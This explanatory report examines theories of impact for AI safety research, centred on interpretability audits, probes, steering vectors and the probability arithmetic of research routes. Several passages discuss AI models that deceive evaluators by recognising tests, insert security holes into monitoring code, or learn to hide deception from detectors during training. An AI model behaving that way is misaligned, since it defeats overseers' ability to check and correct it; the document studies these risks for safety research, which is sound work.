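# Theories of impact as a standard for judging AI safety research

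## What a theory of impact is and why researchers are asked for one

In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, a theory of impact is an explanation of how a piece of research would lower the chance of catastrophe. For example, researchers who develop a way to detect deception in language models could justify their work by writing that understanding models matters for safety. They could instead write that the team that approves a company's new models will run the detector before each release and hold back any model that tests positive, so the company will not deploy a system that behaved well only because it recognised the test. The second justification includes a user, a decision and an averted harm, and critics can dispute each of them. They might argue that the release team would ignore the result, or that the detector works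 only on models too weak to be dangerous.

The route is the whole causal chain in such a justification, and a link is a step that must hold for the chain to work. A good route also has to make a difference compared with what would have happened without the work. That difference is the work's counterfactual effect. If the release team already had an equally good detector, every link in the example could hold and the paper would still change nothing. Many writers say "theory of change" instead of "theory of impact", and this report treats the two as synonyms.

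### Neighbouring terms

An ordinary motivation paragraph is easy to mistake for a theory of impact. In its guide *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, Effective Thesis gives students this example: "My thesis focuses on mechanistic interpretability because AI Safety is an important problem." The organisation calls this a good starting point but not yet a theory of change, because it leaves out what the student hopes to discover and who might use it. In the improved version, the student compares safety protocols for deploying models and works with a company to change its internal policies, which could reduce the risk of unintended model behaviour. The revision is odd because it replaces interpretability with a topic that has an obvious user, without identifying a user for the original topic.

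A threat model describes how a catastrophe would come about, such as people losing control of a powerful system or a group using one to build weapons. It doesn't explain how research would help prevent the catastrophe, so someone can have a very detailed threat model and no idea which experiment would help. A theory of impact needs at least a rough threat model, because it has to identify what the research would avert. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers both research on the likeliest ways AI could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential and research on which kinds of work could make that less likely. Its examples include setting out technical problems with arguments that solving them would reduce the risk, and arguing that an existing set of such problems is misguided. Criticizing a theory of impact is therefore also safety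 research under this definition.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has written both a research agenda and a theory of impact for AI governance, the study of how societies and institutions should handle advanced AI. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* frames the problem and lists questions that could prove pivotal. A separate essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020), covers what happens after somebody answers them. It proposes that people such as chief executives, diplomats or AI researchers will at some point make decisions that matter, and that research should supply "assets" that help them decide well, such as a technical solution or a trusted adviser. Dafoe guesses that around 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product, mainly the people it trains and the standing it gives them. So a theory of impact need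 not depend on a paper's findings, although it is much harder to check whether research helped by "growing the field" than by producing a tool such as a detector.

On the largest scale there is the theory of victory, an account of how the whole problem gets solved. The research group Convergence Analysis, in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, borrows the term from warfare and splits it into an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The standard for the endgame is severe: the risk must be so low that the expected time to failure runs to several hundreds or thousands of years. The group discusses three candidates:

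- an international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold;
- a single well-controlled AI system, or AI-enhanced agency, with the power to enforce security;
- a sustained lead for defensive uses of AI over offensive ones.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses "strategic visions" for much the same idea. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, LawAI counts five terms for theories of change in governance alone. The deception detector is not a theory of victory, but it might help under several of them, and Convergence Analysis suggests preferring such work when no single endgame is clearly best.

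McLean (2024) asked about impact at two scales in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to describe what it had done, which is a request for a theory of victory. He also asked which research direction would reduce the risk most, "what is its theory of change", and whether it could backfire.

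### Origins in programme evaluation and at DARPA

Effective Thesis notes that theories of change are common in global development, non-profits and policy. A main source of the idea is the evaluation of US anti-poverty programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that every social programme depends on assumptions about how and why it will work. She argued that evaluators should write out those assumptions in as much detail as they can, then collect data on each.

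Weiss's example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The sponsors assume that these people lack work habits and skills, and that teaching them both will get them jobs. Weiss breaks this into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people must hear of the scheme, sign up and keep attending. The trainers must teach skills that employers want, jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. Any of these steps can fail, and Weiss thought this explained why the benefits were usually so small. Even the best schemes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. In one celebrated San Diego programme, about 6 percent more of the participants than of a control group were in work after two years, and part of the gap had faded by the fifth. Writing out the steps also helps people notice rival explanations. If young people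 are out of work because there are too few entry-level jobs, excellent training will not help much.

Weiss thought the method could also help the people running a programme, who often hold different theories without noticing. She imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection working under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours, so that at the extreme their efforts cancel out. But she warned that "grandiose promises" would be premature because so few large evaluations had used the method.

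Later reviews support her caution. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published evaluations of this type. The approach exposed unnecessary components in at least one case, but the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the programme's theory. Ten years after a later chapter by Weiss, Rogers's *Theory-Based Evaluation* found that programme theory was commonplace but often used simplistically. So evaluators had already learned that a team can have a theory of change and never test it.

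Separately, George Heilmeier, who directed the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions for anyone proposing a research programme. According to DARPA's page on the *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still uses them to assess every proposal. Proposers must explain their aim without jargon, describe current practice and its limits, and give the cost and duration. The fourth question is "Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?" The eighth is about the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success. Heilmeier's questions overlap heavily with what AI safety funders and critics want to know, and the one about current practice partly addresses the counterfactual effect. But the list doesn't ask for Weiss's micro-steps, so a proposer can answer "Who cares?" in a sentence without explaining how a laboratory success would reach the people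 who care.

### Why the demand is strong in AI safety

Weiss's evaluators could at least count who had a job after two years. AI safety researchers have no such number for the outcome they care about most, which is whether their work helps prevent a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, and if none ever does, that alone won't show whether deception detectors helped, because the danger may always have been small. Citations and user counts show that people have taken up the work, but that is only one link between research and impact. Researchers have to rely on an argument for the remaining links, at least until someone finds a way to test them.

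In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) complained that AI research lacked any systematic discussion of how to manage unlikely but extreme risks. Their guide to analysing such risks begins with hazard analysis, the engineering practice of tracing how a system could fail. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he wants research to help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) go well, but AGI does not exist yet. He therefore begins with the theory of change and picks an intermediate goal, which his team calls a North Star. He then looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success should indicate progress toward that goal. His example of a North Star is making models believe that nobody is testing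 them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team works through this example, starting from the goal behind it, evaluating how well aligned future models are with what their developers intend.

Choosing research by working back from a desired end state is called backward chaining. In forward chaining, a researcher starts from what she already knows and pursues whatever she can learn next. Exploratory research, which follows curiosity and early findings without a result or use fixed in advance, usually proceeds by forward chaining. DeepMind's team allows for both, but advises people on curiosity-driven projects to limit their time and to find a proxy task to validate their work.

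Sceptical outsiders also ask for theories of impact. According to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, early scepticism about AI catastrophe was reasonable because the claims had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. The field then grew up largely outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that it may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Outsiders who can't rely on familiar academic signals have good reason to ask how the work is supposed to help. Some also suspect safetywashing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it does little or nothing to reduce the risk. A paragraph of motivation doesn't answer that suspicion, because anyone can write one.

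AI safety researchers also ask each other for theories of impact, for reasons closer to those in Weiss's preschool example. *How theory can help AI safety*, written by researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and act), argues that researchers need to share their theories of change, because colleagues elsewhere in the field struggle to see how theoretical work helps and cannot coordinate around reasons they haven't been told.

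Still, asking researchers for a theory of impact has drawbacks. Dafoe points out that grants give researchers an incentive to tell "a compelling, concrete, narrative" about the value of their work, so a well-told theory of impact may reflect practice at writing grant applications. A handful of McLean's interviewees rejected the aim of his project because they thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact. His sample of 17 people, which he calls not necessarily representative, is weak evidence of how common this view is, but it shows that some people in the field also object.

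### The interpretability tools

Much of the argument over theories of impact concerns mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Nanda once compiled a longlist of 19 arguments for how it reduces risk. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. Its developers can print all of these numbers, but that doesn't show them what the numbers mean. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades people thought such models were inscrutable "black boxes", and credits Chris Olah as one of the first to try systematically to open them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's most ambitious aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as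 explicitly as pseudocode, the plain-language outline a programmer writes before the program.

Studying a network one neuron at a time works badly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways around this. Researchers can take the network apart and work out what the pieces do, or they can start with a concept and look for it inside the network.

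Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong to the take-it-apart approach. An SAE is a small second network that breaks the model's activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. If $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the model, a standard SAE computes feature strengths $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to make the following quantity small:

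$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active feature, weighted by $\lambda$. The columns of $D$ have a fixed length so that the SAE cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking $f$ and enlarging $D$. The vector $f$ is usually much longer than $x$, but the penalty keeps most of its entries at zero. Researchers don't specify which features the SAE should find. They read the texts on which a given feature is strongest and guess a label for it, and the guess can be wrong.

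A linear probe requires a concept in advance. The researcher collects activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers, labels them, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Probes take little compute to train and run. Their weakness is the labels, because a probe trained on staged lies may miss a kind of deception that nobody has staged. An accurate probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it.

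A researcher uses a steering vector to change a model's activations instead of measuring them. She takes a direction $v$ that corresponds to a concept, often the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of it to the activation $x$ while the model runs, giving $x + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Nanda reports that when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, these two simple tools do better than more elaborate ones.

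The tools could inform a release decision through an audit, in which a team inside or outside the company examines the finished model for dangerous abilities, hidden goals or behaviour that changes under observation. Ordinary testing can miss these problems because a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour to pass. Auditors might use a steering vector to weaken that recognition and run the tests again, or search an SAE's features for something they had not thought to look for. The deception detector in the opening example would most likely be a linear probe. The detector's theory of impact therefore depends on the probe still working on the new model, and on the company actually holding an audit run by people with the authority to delay a launch.

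## The published lists of theories of impact

On 11 March 2022 Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He kept hearing different arguments for how mechanistic interpretability would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he wanted to think more clearly about them because he worked in the field. Collecting them took him one to three hours. He warned that his thoughts were scattered and early-stage, and that with more effort he could have substantially reduced the number of categories.

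Nanda counts 19 arguments. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a critique from August 2023, counts 20. The difference probably comes from the last entry, which Nanda credits to Tao Lin and which doesn't appear in the ratings published with the list. Lin's idea is to reward a model during training when researchers can explain its behaviour briefly. The hope is that a model which reports what it knows has a shorter explanation than one which works out what a human would believe and reports that.

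### Nanda's arguments

Nanda didn't sort his entries, but most of them fall into a few families. One family is auditing a finished model, which he says would give us a second chance. He separately lists a weaker version in which auditors look only for deception. They might be able to do this by examining random parts of the model without understanding the whole, so he sees it as the route to take if interpretability turns out harder than he hopes. In a third version, developers audit during training, so they can abandon a bad run before spending much money on it and make many attempts.

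Interpretability could also improve training. People who rate a model's answers could look at how it arrived at them, and reward it for the right reasons as well as the right answers. When developers use AI systems to help supervise more capable ones, they could use interpretability to check each system before relying on it. Most directly, they could add an interpretability tool's output to the score that training tries to improve.

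Other arguments are about what researchers could learn. They could find out why a model gives a bad answer, which would speed up most other safety work. They could look for real examples of threats that had been only theoretical, such as a model that seems well behaved but is deceiving its developers. Finding one might bring sceptics into the field or help people agree to slow AI development. Researchers might also learn general laws about how networks change as they grow, and use them to predict future systems. Nanda's example is that some abilities appear suddenly during training.

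The remaining families concern institutions and habits. Companies that can inspect each other's models could trust each other more, and regulators could write stricter rules if they had tools to check compliance. The culture of machine learning might also change. Nanda repeats Chris Olah's analogy that someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might not worry about a bigger bridge, but anyone who has seen a proper structural analysis will notice when one is missing.

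Nanda then had a small discussion group quickly score each argument out of 10. This table ranks the arguments by those scores, with 1 as the best.

| Family | Arguments, with their place in the group's order |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Looking for deception in a finished model (2); checking a finished model for any misalignment (3); auditing a training run (10) |
| Better training | Checking each system used in supervision (5); intervening during training (6); better human feedback (8); a tool in the training score (13) |
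| Evidence and research speed | Speeding up other alignment research (1); evidence for or against threat models (4) |
| Prediction | Predicting future systems (7); forecasting sudden changes (11) |
| Coordination and regulation | Norms for companies before deployment (12); regulation (18); trust between developers (19) |
| Cultural change | Better understanding of how models fail (14); making present ignorance more obvious (16) |
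| Others | Training AI systems to interpret other AI systems (9); doubting the need for a theory of impact (15); learning from a model's internals instead of deploying it (17) |

The group put the technical uses near the top and two of the institutional ones last. The ranking is weak evidence about which arguments are good. Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and told readers not to expect participants to stand by them. Participants were also just asked to rate each theory out of 10, without being told whether a high score meant that the route was likely to work or that it would matter a great deal if it did, so two people could agree completely about regulation and still score it differently.

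### The dispute over auditing

Among the highly rated arguments, the group disagreed most about auditing a finished model. Nanda was much keener on it than the others, and he doubted that developers could use interpretability tools in training without breaking them. Training adjusts a model to improve a score, and if that score includes a deception detector's output, training may move the deception somewhere the detector can't read. A model that has never trained against the detector gets no feedback about which of its thoughts the detector picks up, so it might be easy to catch even if it deceives well enough to pass every test of its behavior. Nanda compared this to sophisticated aliens reading his mind, since he would have no idea how to think deceptively without their noticing.

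Others in the group thought a clever model might not need to hide anything. It could learn to act on habit without thinking the plan through, so an audit would find no deceptive thought at the time. They wanted to use the tool during training. A sophisticated deceiver could fool it, but training would probably have to produce a clumsy deceiver first, and the tool could steer training away from deception at that stage.

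This disagreement affects what an interpretability researcher should build. An auditor can accept a slow, expensive tool that needs a team of experts, since they will use it once per model, but a tool that runs throughout training has to be cheap to run, automatic and hard to evade. Researchers can test part of the disagreement by training a model against a detector and checking whether the deception disappears or only becomes undetectable.

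### Whether anyone needs a theory of impact

One entry on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, "Epistemic learned helplessness", rejects the demand for a theory of impact. The phrase means giving up on following clever arguments because one can't reliably tell the sound ones from the unsound. Nanda asks "do we even need a theory of impact?" and in what world it would not help to understand how black-box systems work. The group ranked this entry fifteenth out of 19.

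The question is meant to be rhetorical, but understanding would not help much if it came after the dangerous systems did, or if companies ignored it. It could do harm if developers used it mainly to build more capable models. For example, a finding that some layers of a model store little information could help a company make the next model cheaper to run. Still, understanding would help in so many imaginable situations that a researcher might reasonably pursue it without knowing which one will arise.

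Nanda moved some way towards this position. Reviewing the list later, he wrote that he went back and forth on how much researchers should think about theories of impact day to day, rather than just doing good science and taking easy opportunities to be useful. Either way, he preferred having several theories in mind to "carefully back-chaining from a specific and fragile theory of change". He also thought the list's main point, that interpretability can help in many ways, still held after the 2023 critique.

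### Later lists

Other researchers soon made their own lists. A second one for interpretability came out in April 2022. One for the science of deep learning, the study of how networks learn and when they acquire particular abilities, followed that December. Its central argument resembles Nanda's entry on prediction. Auditors can only examine a model that already exists, but with a good enough science, developers might be able to predict a model's abilities from its design, its data and the amount of computing power before they train it. If larger models deceive and smaller ones don't, such a forecast would be more useful than a test, because a deceptive model would pass the test.

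The December list differs from Nanda's because its author was arguing for a research agenda as well as collecting reasons. He separates reasons about the research itself from side benefits, such as attracting academics who already study similar questions, and says nobody should choose an agenda for its side benefits. He also says the agenda will be useful only if dangerous AI systems turn out to be neural networks trained in roughly the way they are now. Nanda's entries mostly don't state such conditions.

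In the summer of 2023 the organiser of a workshop for AI researchers ran an exercise using 11 "impact stories" for work on model internals. Participants picked the ones that excited them and discussed what success would look like and how the work might fail. The organiser chose "model internals" over "interpretability" because some of the stories don't require any human to understand anything. For example, a monitor could flag that a model had produced an answer by an unusual internal process without anybody knowing what the process was.

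The exercise also improves on Nanda's list by considering rival methods. To find out whether a model can manipulate people, auditors could search its internals for that ability, or they could train a copy to be manipulative and measure how well it does. If training a copy works, searching the internals has a smaller counterfactual effect than it seems to. Before the workshop, three safety researchers who volunteered comments also disagreed, each naming a different favourite. This surprised the organiser, though all three were already interested in the topic.

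Auditing, which takes up three entries on Nanda's list, got a list to itself in November 2023.

### Google DeepMind's three favourites

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda was by then leading, published a shorter list of three theories of change that it favours, alongside an account of how it now chooses projects. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but bad at being complete or precise. It therefore dropped routes to impact that need a high-confidence explanation of a whole model, such as proving that a system is aligned.

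The first favourite is a "science of misalignment". If a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it, the developers need to know whether it was scheming, which would be cause for alarm, or confused, which would need only an ordinary fix. Interpretability researchers would study the incident and collect evidence for and against each explanation. This is much easier than certifying that a model will never misbehave, because they only have to answer a specific question about one event. The team admits that this leaves open the harder case of a model that seems aligned but may be deceiving everyone.

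The second is to help other areas of safety where they are weak. For example, researchers could use steering vectors to stop a model recognising tests, or compare a model before and after safety training to find out what the training actually changed. They could also protect chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That reasoning is informative now, but changes in training could make it less so.

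The third favourite belongs to AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm. Linear probes suit this well because they reuse computation the model already performs, so a company could run them on everything and send only the suspicious cases to a slower, more expensive check. But the team thinks interpretability has a limited role in control. One attraction of control is that developers can evaluate a set of safeguards by having a model try to defeat them. If the safeguards include an interpretability tool, developers can no longer rely on that test to measure how much protection they provide.

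The team also describes a fourth area as exciting, using a model's internals to influence its training. Nanda doubted this proposal in 2022, and the team shares a narrower version of those doubts. It says that enough pressure from training breaks any such intervention, and it has most hope for methods that nudge a model towards one of two solutions that are about equally easy to learn. It adds that companies would have to change their standard training systems considerably, and that the method would have to beat the simple alternative of getting better training data.

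None of the three favourites corresponds to Nanda's entries on regulation, company norms or the culture of machine learning, although good evidence about a misbehaving model would help anyone arguing for a slowdown. The team doesn't strictly require work to fit one of the three. For exploratory work on settings that look useful from several angles, it asks only for "at least one somewhat plausible story" about how the work helps. It also supports tools that make today's models safer, even without a clear theory of change for AGI, provided that people outside interpretability use them.

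### The annual Shallow review

Unlike the lists so far, which come from people describing their own field, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers technical AI safety as a whole. This third annual edition sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. For most agendas the reviewers give a theory of change, names, funders, published criticism and a rough number of full-time staff. They also record a "target case", meaning how difficult a version of the alignment problem they think the agenda is meant to address. For AI control this is the worst case, where models seek power and deceive from the start.

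The reviewers write that they "are not specialists in almost any of it" and that they spent about two hours on each entry. They asked ten friends in the field to review a draft, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Some errors remained after these checks. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the titles of the three outputs in its entry were invented, although the links led to real work, and that a listed critique did not seem to exist. The reviewers had used language models for parts of the processing.

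Some entries are good. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the subject is research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and the theory of change has three steps:

1. Find methods that supervise a more capable model better than the usual one, in which people rate answers and training favours the answers they prefer.
2. Track whether those methods fail as models become more capable.
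3. Keep the stronger models aligned by amplifying the weak supervision and measuring where it breaks.

The entry describes its steps in enough detail for a reader to find the weaknesses. The second step could fail if the supervisor can't tell that it has been fooled, and the third would help only if a developer stops when the measurements look bad. The entry doesn't identify who would decide to stop.

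Two other agendas in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety share an identical theory of change. *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering a model while it runs. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers a training method in which developers deliberately ask a model for mild misbehaviour, so that misbehaving a little doesn't make it more inclined to misbehave in general. The shared text begins "LLMs don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI" and then lists the assumptions that progress is smooth, that deception at the first attempt is hard, that a model doesn't develop hidden goals of its own, and that training it to do what people want also stops it doing what they don't want.

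The text is repeated because the reviewers wrote it once, in the long version of the review, for a whole family of methods that they call "iterative alignment". The website copies it to each member of the family. Even so, neither method has its own theory of impact. The text describes a world in which ordinary training works fairly well, and it's unclear what steering or inoculation prompting would add in that world. Because the text is the same for both methods, it can't help a funder choose between them.

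Outsiders can also oversimplify an agenda that has a published theory. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) says that researchers can rapidly build monitoring and control tools with immediate, measurable effects on problems such as hidden goals. That roughly covers DeepMind's third favourite theory of impact, but it leaves out the first, deciding whether a model was scheming or confused, and the team's reservations about its own routes to impact. Some organisations give outsiders little to summarise. The reviewers entered "None" for OpenAI's public alignment agenda in 2025, and noted that one of its researchers, Boaz Barak, offers personal views.

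The 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, so on the same schedule the next would be due around December 2026. It may take a different form, because the reviewers expect the field to outgrow a list made by hand, and one of them said in the comments that they were considering replacing the annual editions with one they update continuously.

### Probabilities, costs and harms

These lists make routes easy to compare, but none gives a probability that a route will work. Nanda's group gave scores, which are not probabilities, and DeepMind's team explains its preferences in words. The lists also give only partial information about the resources each route requires. The Shallow review estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalization and that more than 100 work on safeguards such as filters and monitors, but it gives no estimate for steering or inoculation prompting.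 These figures show how many people work on some routes, but a funder would also need to know what another ten people would achieve.

The lists give even less attention to harms. Nanda's list contains only ways interpretability could help. The 2023 workshop exercise includes one danger, that progress in interpretability could make people feel safer than they are. For example, a company might pass its own audit, publish the result and deploy a model it would otherwise have held back. The research would then affect deployment by the same route as in the deception detector example, but with the opposite effect.

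A long list can also make a case look stronger than it is. Many of Nanda's 19 arguments depend on having tools that give trustworthy answers about models far more capable than today's, so they are not independent chances of success. Without those tools, auditing fails, and so do regulation that relies on audits and the trust companies gain from inspecting each other's models. Some arguments would still hold, such as Olah's bridge analogy, which requires only enough understanding of simpler models to make people notice how little they understand about the latest one.

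## The parts of a concrete route and how its links combine

To put a probability on one of Nanda's arguments, people need to know what would have to happen for it to come true. "Audit the finished model" doesn't specify who does the auditing, what they are looking for, or what changes if they find it. A complete route has seven parts. The threat is the catastrophe that the work should help avert, and the result sought is what the researchers hope to find or build. The user is whoever picks the result up, and the decision is what that user would do differently because of it. Timing is whether the result arrives before the decision is made. The other two parts are the counterfactual effect and the harms the work could do.

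### Turning a vague claim into a route

The student in Effective Thesis's example could have kept interpretability as a topic and still named a user. If the thesis were about linear probes for deception, the claim could look like this.

| Part | What the student would write |
|---|---|
| Threat | A company releases a model that behaved well in tests only because it recognised them, and people permanently lose control of it |
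| Result sought | A deception probe that researchers fit on one version of a model and that still works on the next version |
| User | The team that examines each new model before release |
| Decision | Whether to release the model or hold it back for more work |
| Timing | The method exists before models can do this kind of damage, and the team can run it in the few weeks between training and release |
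| Counterfactual effect | The company's own researchers would probably run the same experiment within a year, so the thesis brings the result forward by a year at most |
| Possible harms | A clean result could persuade the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back |

Someone who knows the company might reply that the release team gets three days, or that the sales department makes the decision. Writing out the route also shows the student that a negative result would be useful, because a team that knows the probe fails on new versions can stop relying on it.

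Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet of 15 questions, which researchers answer about their own papers, is close to a standard form for this. Researchers explain how the work should reduce the risk, which failures it affects directly or indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life. They tick boxes for known weaknesses, such as findings that depend on strong theoretical assumptions. They must also name a way the work could speed up AI capabilities or bring the danger closer.

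None of the 15 questions is about who would use the result or which decision it would change. The sample sheet for a paper on adversarial training shows why this matters. In adversarial training, developers train a network on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the method could eventually stop a powerful AI system from exploiting flaws in the objective its developers gave it. They mention early on that it reduces accuracy and lengthens training, but they don't add until the last answer, under other considerations, that for these reasons most image classifiers in real use don't include it. The route therefore had no user yet, though they hope that further research will reduce these drawbacks.

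The sheets handle harm better. One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's papers tested whether AI agents behave morally in 25 text adventure games, and the team sped up text generation in a widely used software library so that the experiments would run in reasonable time. They disclose on the sheet that this helps capabilities research, and argue that the effect was small because other tools already gave similar speedups. Comparing the work with existing tools is the right test, because a harm, like a benefit, counts only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. The worry about advancing capabilities is larger for interpretability, and *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* lists it among its objections.

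Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring the side effect of safety research on general capabilities. Researchers who improve a model's ability to spot unusual inputs, for example, should also report whether the model became more accurate in general, because a method that raises both may only have made the model more capable. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) discussed the possible benefits and risks of 29 research directions, but they called their assessment method "highly rudimentary".

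### The arithmetic

Once a researcher has written out the links, their probabilities combine by multiplication:

$$\text{reduction} = P(T) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(L_i \mid T, L_1, \dots, L_{i-1}) \times c \; - \; r$$

$P(T)$ is the chance that the threat comes true if nobody does this kind of work. Each $L_i$ is a link, and its probability is conditional on the threat being real and every earlier link having held. The counterfactual share $c$ is the part of the benefit that nobody else would have supplied, and $r$ is any risk the work adds.

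Take the auditing route. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The threat has a 10% chance. The method works with probability 0.3, the developer uses it with probability 0.6, the developer acts on the finding with probability 0.5, and the action averts the harm with probability 0.5. The links multiply to

$$0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.045$$

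So the route averts 4.5% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, which lowers the 10% risk by 0.45 percentage points. If there is a 70% chance that somebody else would have supplied an equally good detector in time, the counterfactual share is 0.3 and the reduction is 0.135 points. If the audit also makes the company comfortable releasing models it would have held back, and this adds 0.2 points of risk, the work increases risk by 0.065 points overall.

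The formula only counts worlds where the threat is real, so a probe's success rate should be its rate in those worlds. A probe might work on 60% of new models in general but only 30% of models that hide what they are doing. If the threat involves models that hide what they are doing, the figure to use is 30%. It's also easy to apply the counterfactual share twice. If a 10% estimate for the threat already allows for the detectors other people will build, their contribution shouldn't be removed again.

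A single project also rarely supplies a whole link. The 0.3 is the chance that the field as a whole ends up with a working method. If the student's thesis raises it to 0.31, the reduction is 0.015 points before any counterfactual discount. A change that small could still justify a thesis if the catastrophe would kill billions of people. But that conclusion depends on the thesis raising the chance by 0.01 rather than 0.001, and nobody can tell which it did.

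### Why long lists do not add up

A small calculation shows how much it matters that many of Nanda's 19 arguments depend on the same tools. Suppose a research programme has ten routes, each with a product of 0.045. Adding them gives 0.45, but that counts a world in which two routes both succeed twice. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{10} \approx 0.37$$

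But if all ten need the same interpretability method to work, the 0.3 is one event that they share, and each route has 0.15 left for its other links:

$$0.3 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.15)^{10}\right) \approx 0.24$$

With a hundred routes, the chance that at least one succeeds gets very close to 0.3. It can't exceed 0.3, because every route fails in the 70% of cases where the method doesn't work. If the ten routes also depend on the same developer being willing to use the method, the limit is 0.18.

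In the shared case, an eleventh route would add less than 0.01 to the chance of success, while raising the shared link from 0.3 to 0.4 would add 0.08. So a team with ten uses for a tool that may not work should improve the tool before looking for more uses. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a long list of alternatives can make an event look too likely. This is the reverse of a better-known mistake, making an event look too unlikely by listing many steps that it requires.

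### Shah's comparison of auditing and training

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, compared two routes by their number of links when he replied to Nanda's list in 2022. Nanda wanted to use interpretability tools to audit a finished model, and Shah preferred to use them during training. He objected that it's hard to say when an audit would make a difference. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If the audit finds that the model would kill everyone, the company holds it back, and then another company that lacks the tools or uses them less carefully releases a similar one.

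Shah thought an audit could still help by convincing other people of the danger and so gaining time. For that to work, people must have been unsure about the risk, the audit must find evidence that persuades most of them, and the extra time must change the outcome. Using the tools in training requires only that the model would otherwise have become deceptive, which the auditing route also requires, and that the tools remove the deception.

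In the illustrative numbers, Shah's objection applies to the 0.5 chance that acting on the finding averts the harm. If a rival would soon release something just as dangerous, that chance might be 0.1, which would lower the product from 0.045 to 0.009 and the reduction from 0.45 points to 0.09.

Shah said that the probability of each link matters as well as the number of links. A route with two links at 0.5 and 0.05 has a 0.025 chance of working, lower than the 0.045 for the four-link auditing route. Nanda's doubt that a tool would survive training amounts to giving a very low probability to the link where the tools remove the deception. Counting links shows where the disagreement is but can't settle it. Shah also said that developers don't have to choose, since they could use one kind of tool in training and keep another for an audit at the end.

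Commenters raised considerations that neither product includes. One pointed out that a second audit isn't an independent chance to pass, because a company that doesn't understand why its first model failed will probably fail in the same way again. Audits are therefore most useful as quality control for a developer who is already doing well. Another thought every major company might come to use the tools. A company with a big lead could then take the time to fix its model, and a company without a big lead could warn its rivals that a certain way of training keeps producing unsafe models.

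A third commenter doubted that developers would act on what they found. Developers might ignore any scheming short of a workable plan to kill many people, or they might train the model until the tool stopped flagging it and then deploy it. The second outcome is worse than a broken link and belongs under added risk in the formula, because the company would be releasing a deceptive model in the belief that it had fixed the problem.

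In March 2023 Shah wrote that his earlier comment had undersold auditing. If other companies know that a developer audits its models thoroughly, they worry less that it will release something dangerous, and may feel less need to race it. An audit could help in this way even if it found nothing. Shah had no strong view on how this would play out but thought it seemed important. He had left it out even though he was thinking specifically about how audits could help, which is a good reason to read a product of links as an estimate for one route and not for everything a piece of research might do.

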